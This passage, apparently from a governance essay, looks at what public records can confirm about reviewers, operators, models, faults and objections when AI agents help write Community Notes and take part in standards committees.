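| People who judged the work | Named reviewers exist and confirm their reviews | They formed their own views and have no hidden ties |
| Operators | A named operator acknowledges its agents | It runs no other accounts and has no hidden stake |
| Model families | Some products post from their vendor's account | Which model ran, and what the authors used |
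| Faults | Public reports, replies and fixes | Nobody left out faults reported in private |
| Open objections | Public objections and the answers to them | Nobody objected in private or gave up |

A personhood credential could strengthen the first field, but only by confirming that each reviewer is a distinct person.

Community Notes is also only partly transparent. X publishes its code and ratings, so outsiders can recalculate the results. X requires automated writers to enrol as AI Note Writers, and R Street could identify their accounts in the public data. But R Street reports that X hasn't published who operates the accounts or which models they use. The Community Writer is an exception, since its public code lists its accounts. The public data don't show which raters consulted a chatbot.

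A standards committee could use the same five fields, grouping people by the interests they represent. Suppose 30 manufacturers support a draft and the only two consumer groups oppose it. The total shows 94% support, but the count by interest shows no support from consumer groups. The committee could use the fourth field to list faults that agents found and name the member who checked each one. It would list an agent's unanswered objection among the open ones, but it wouldn't count the agent as a supporter or an opponent.
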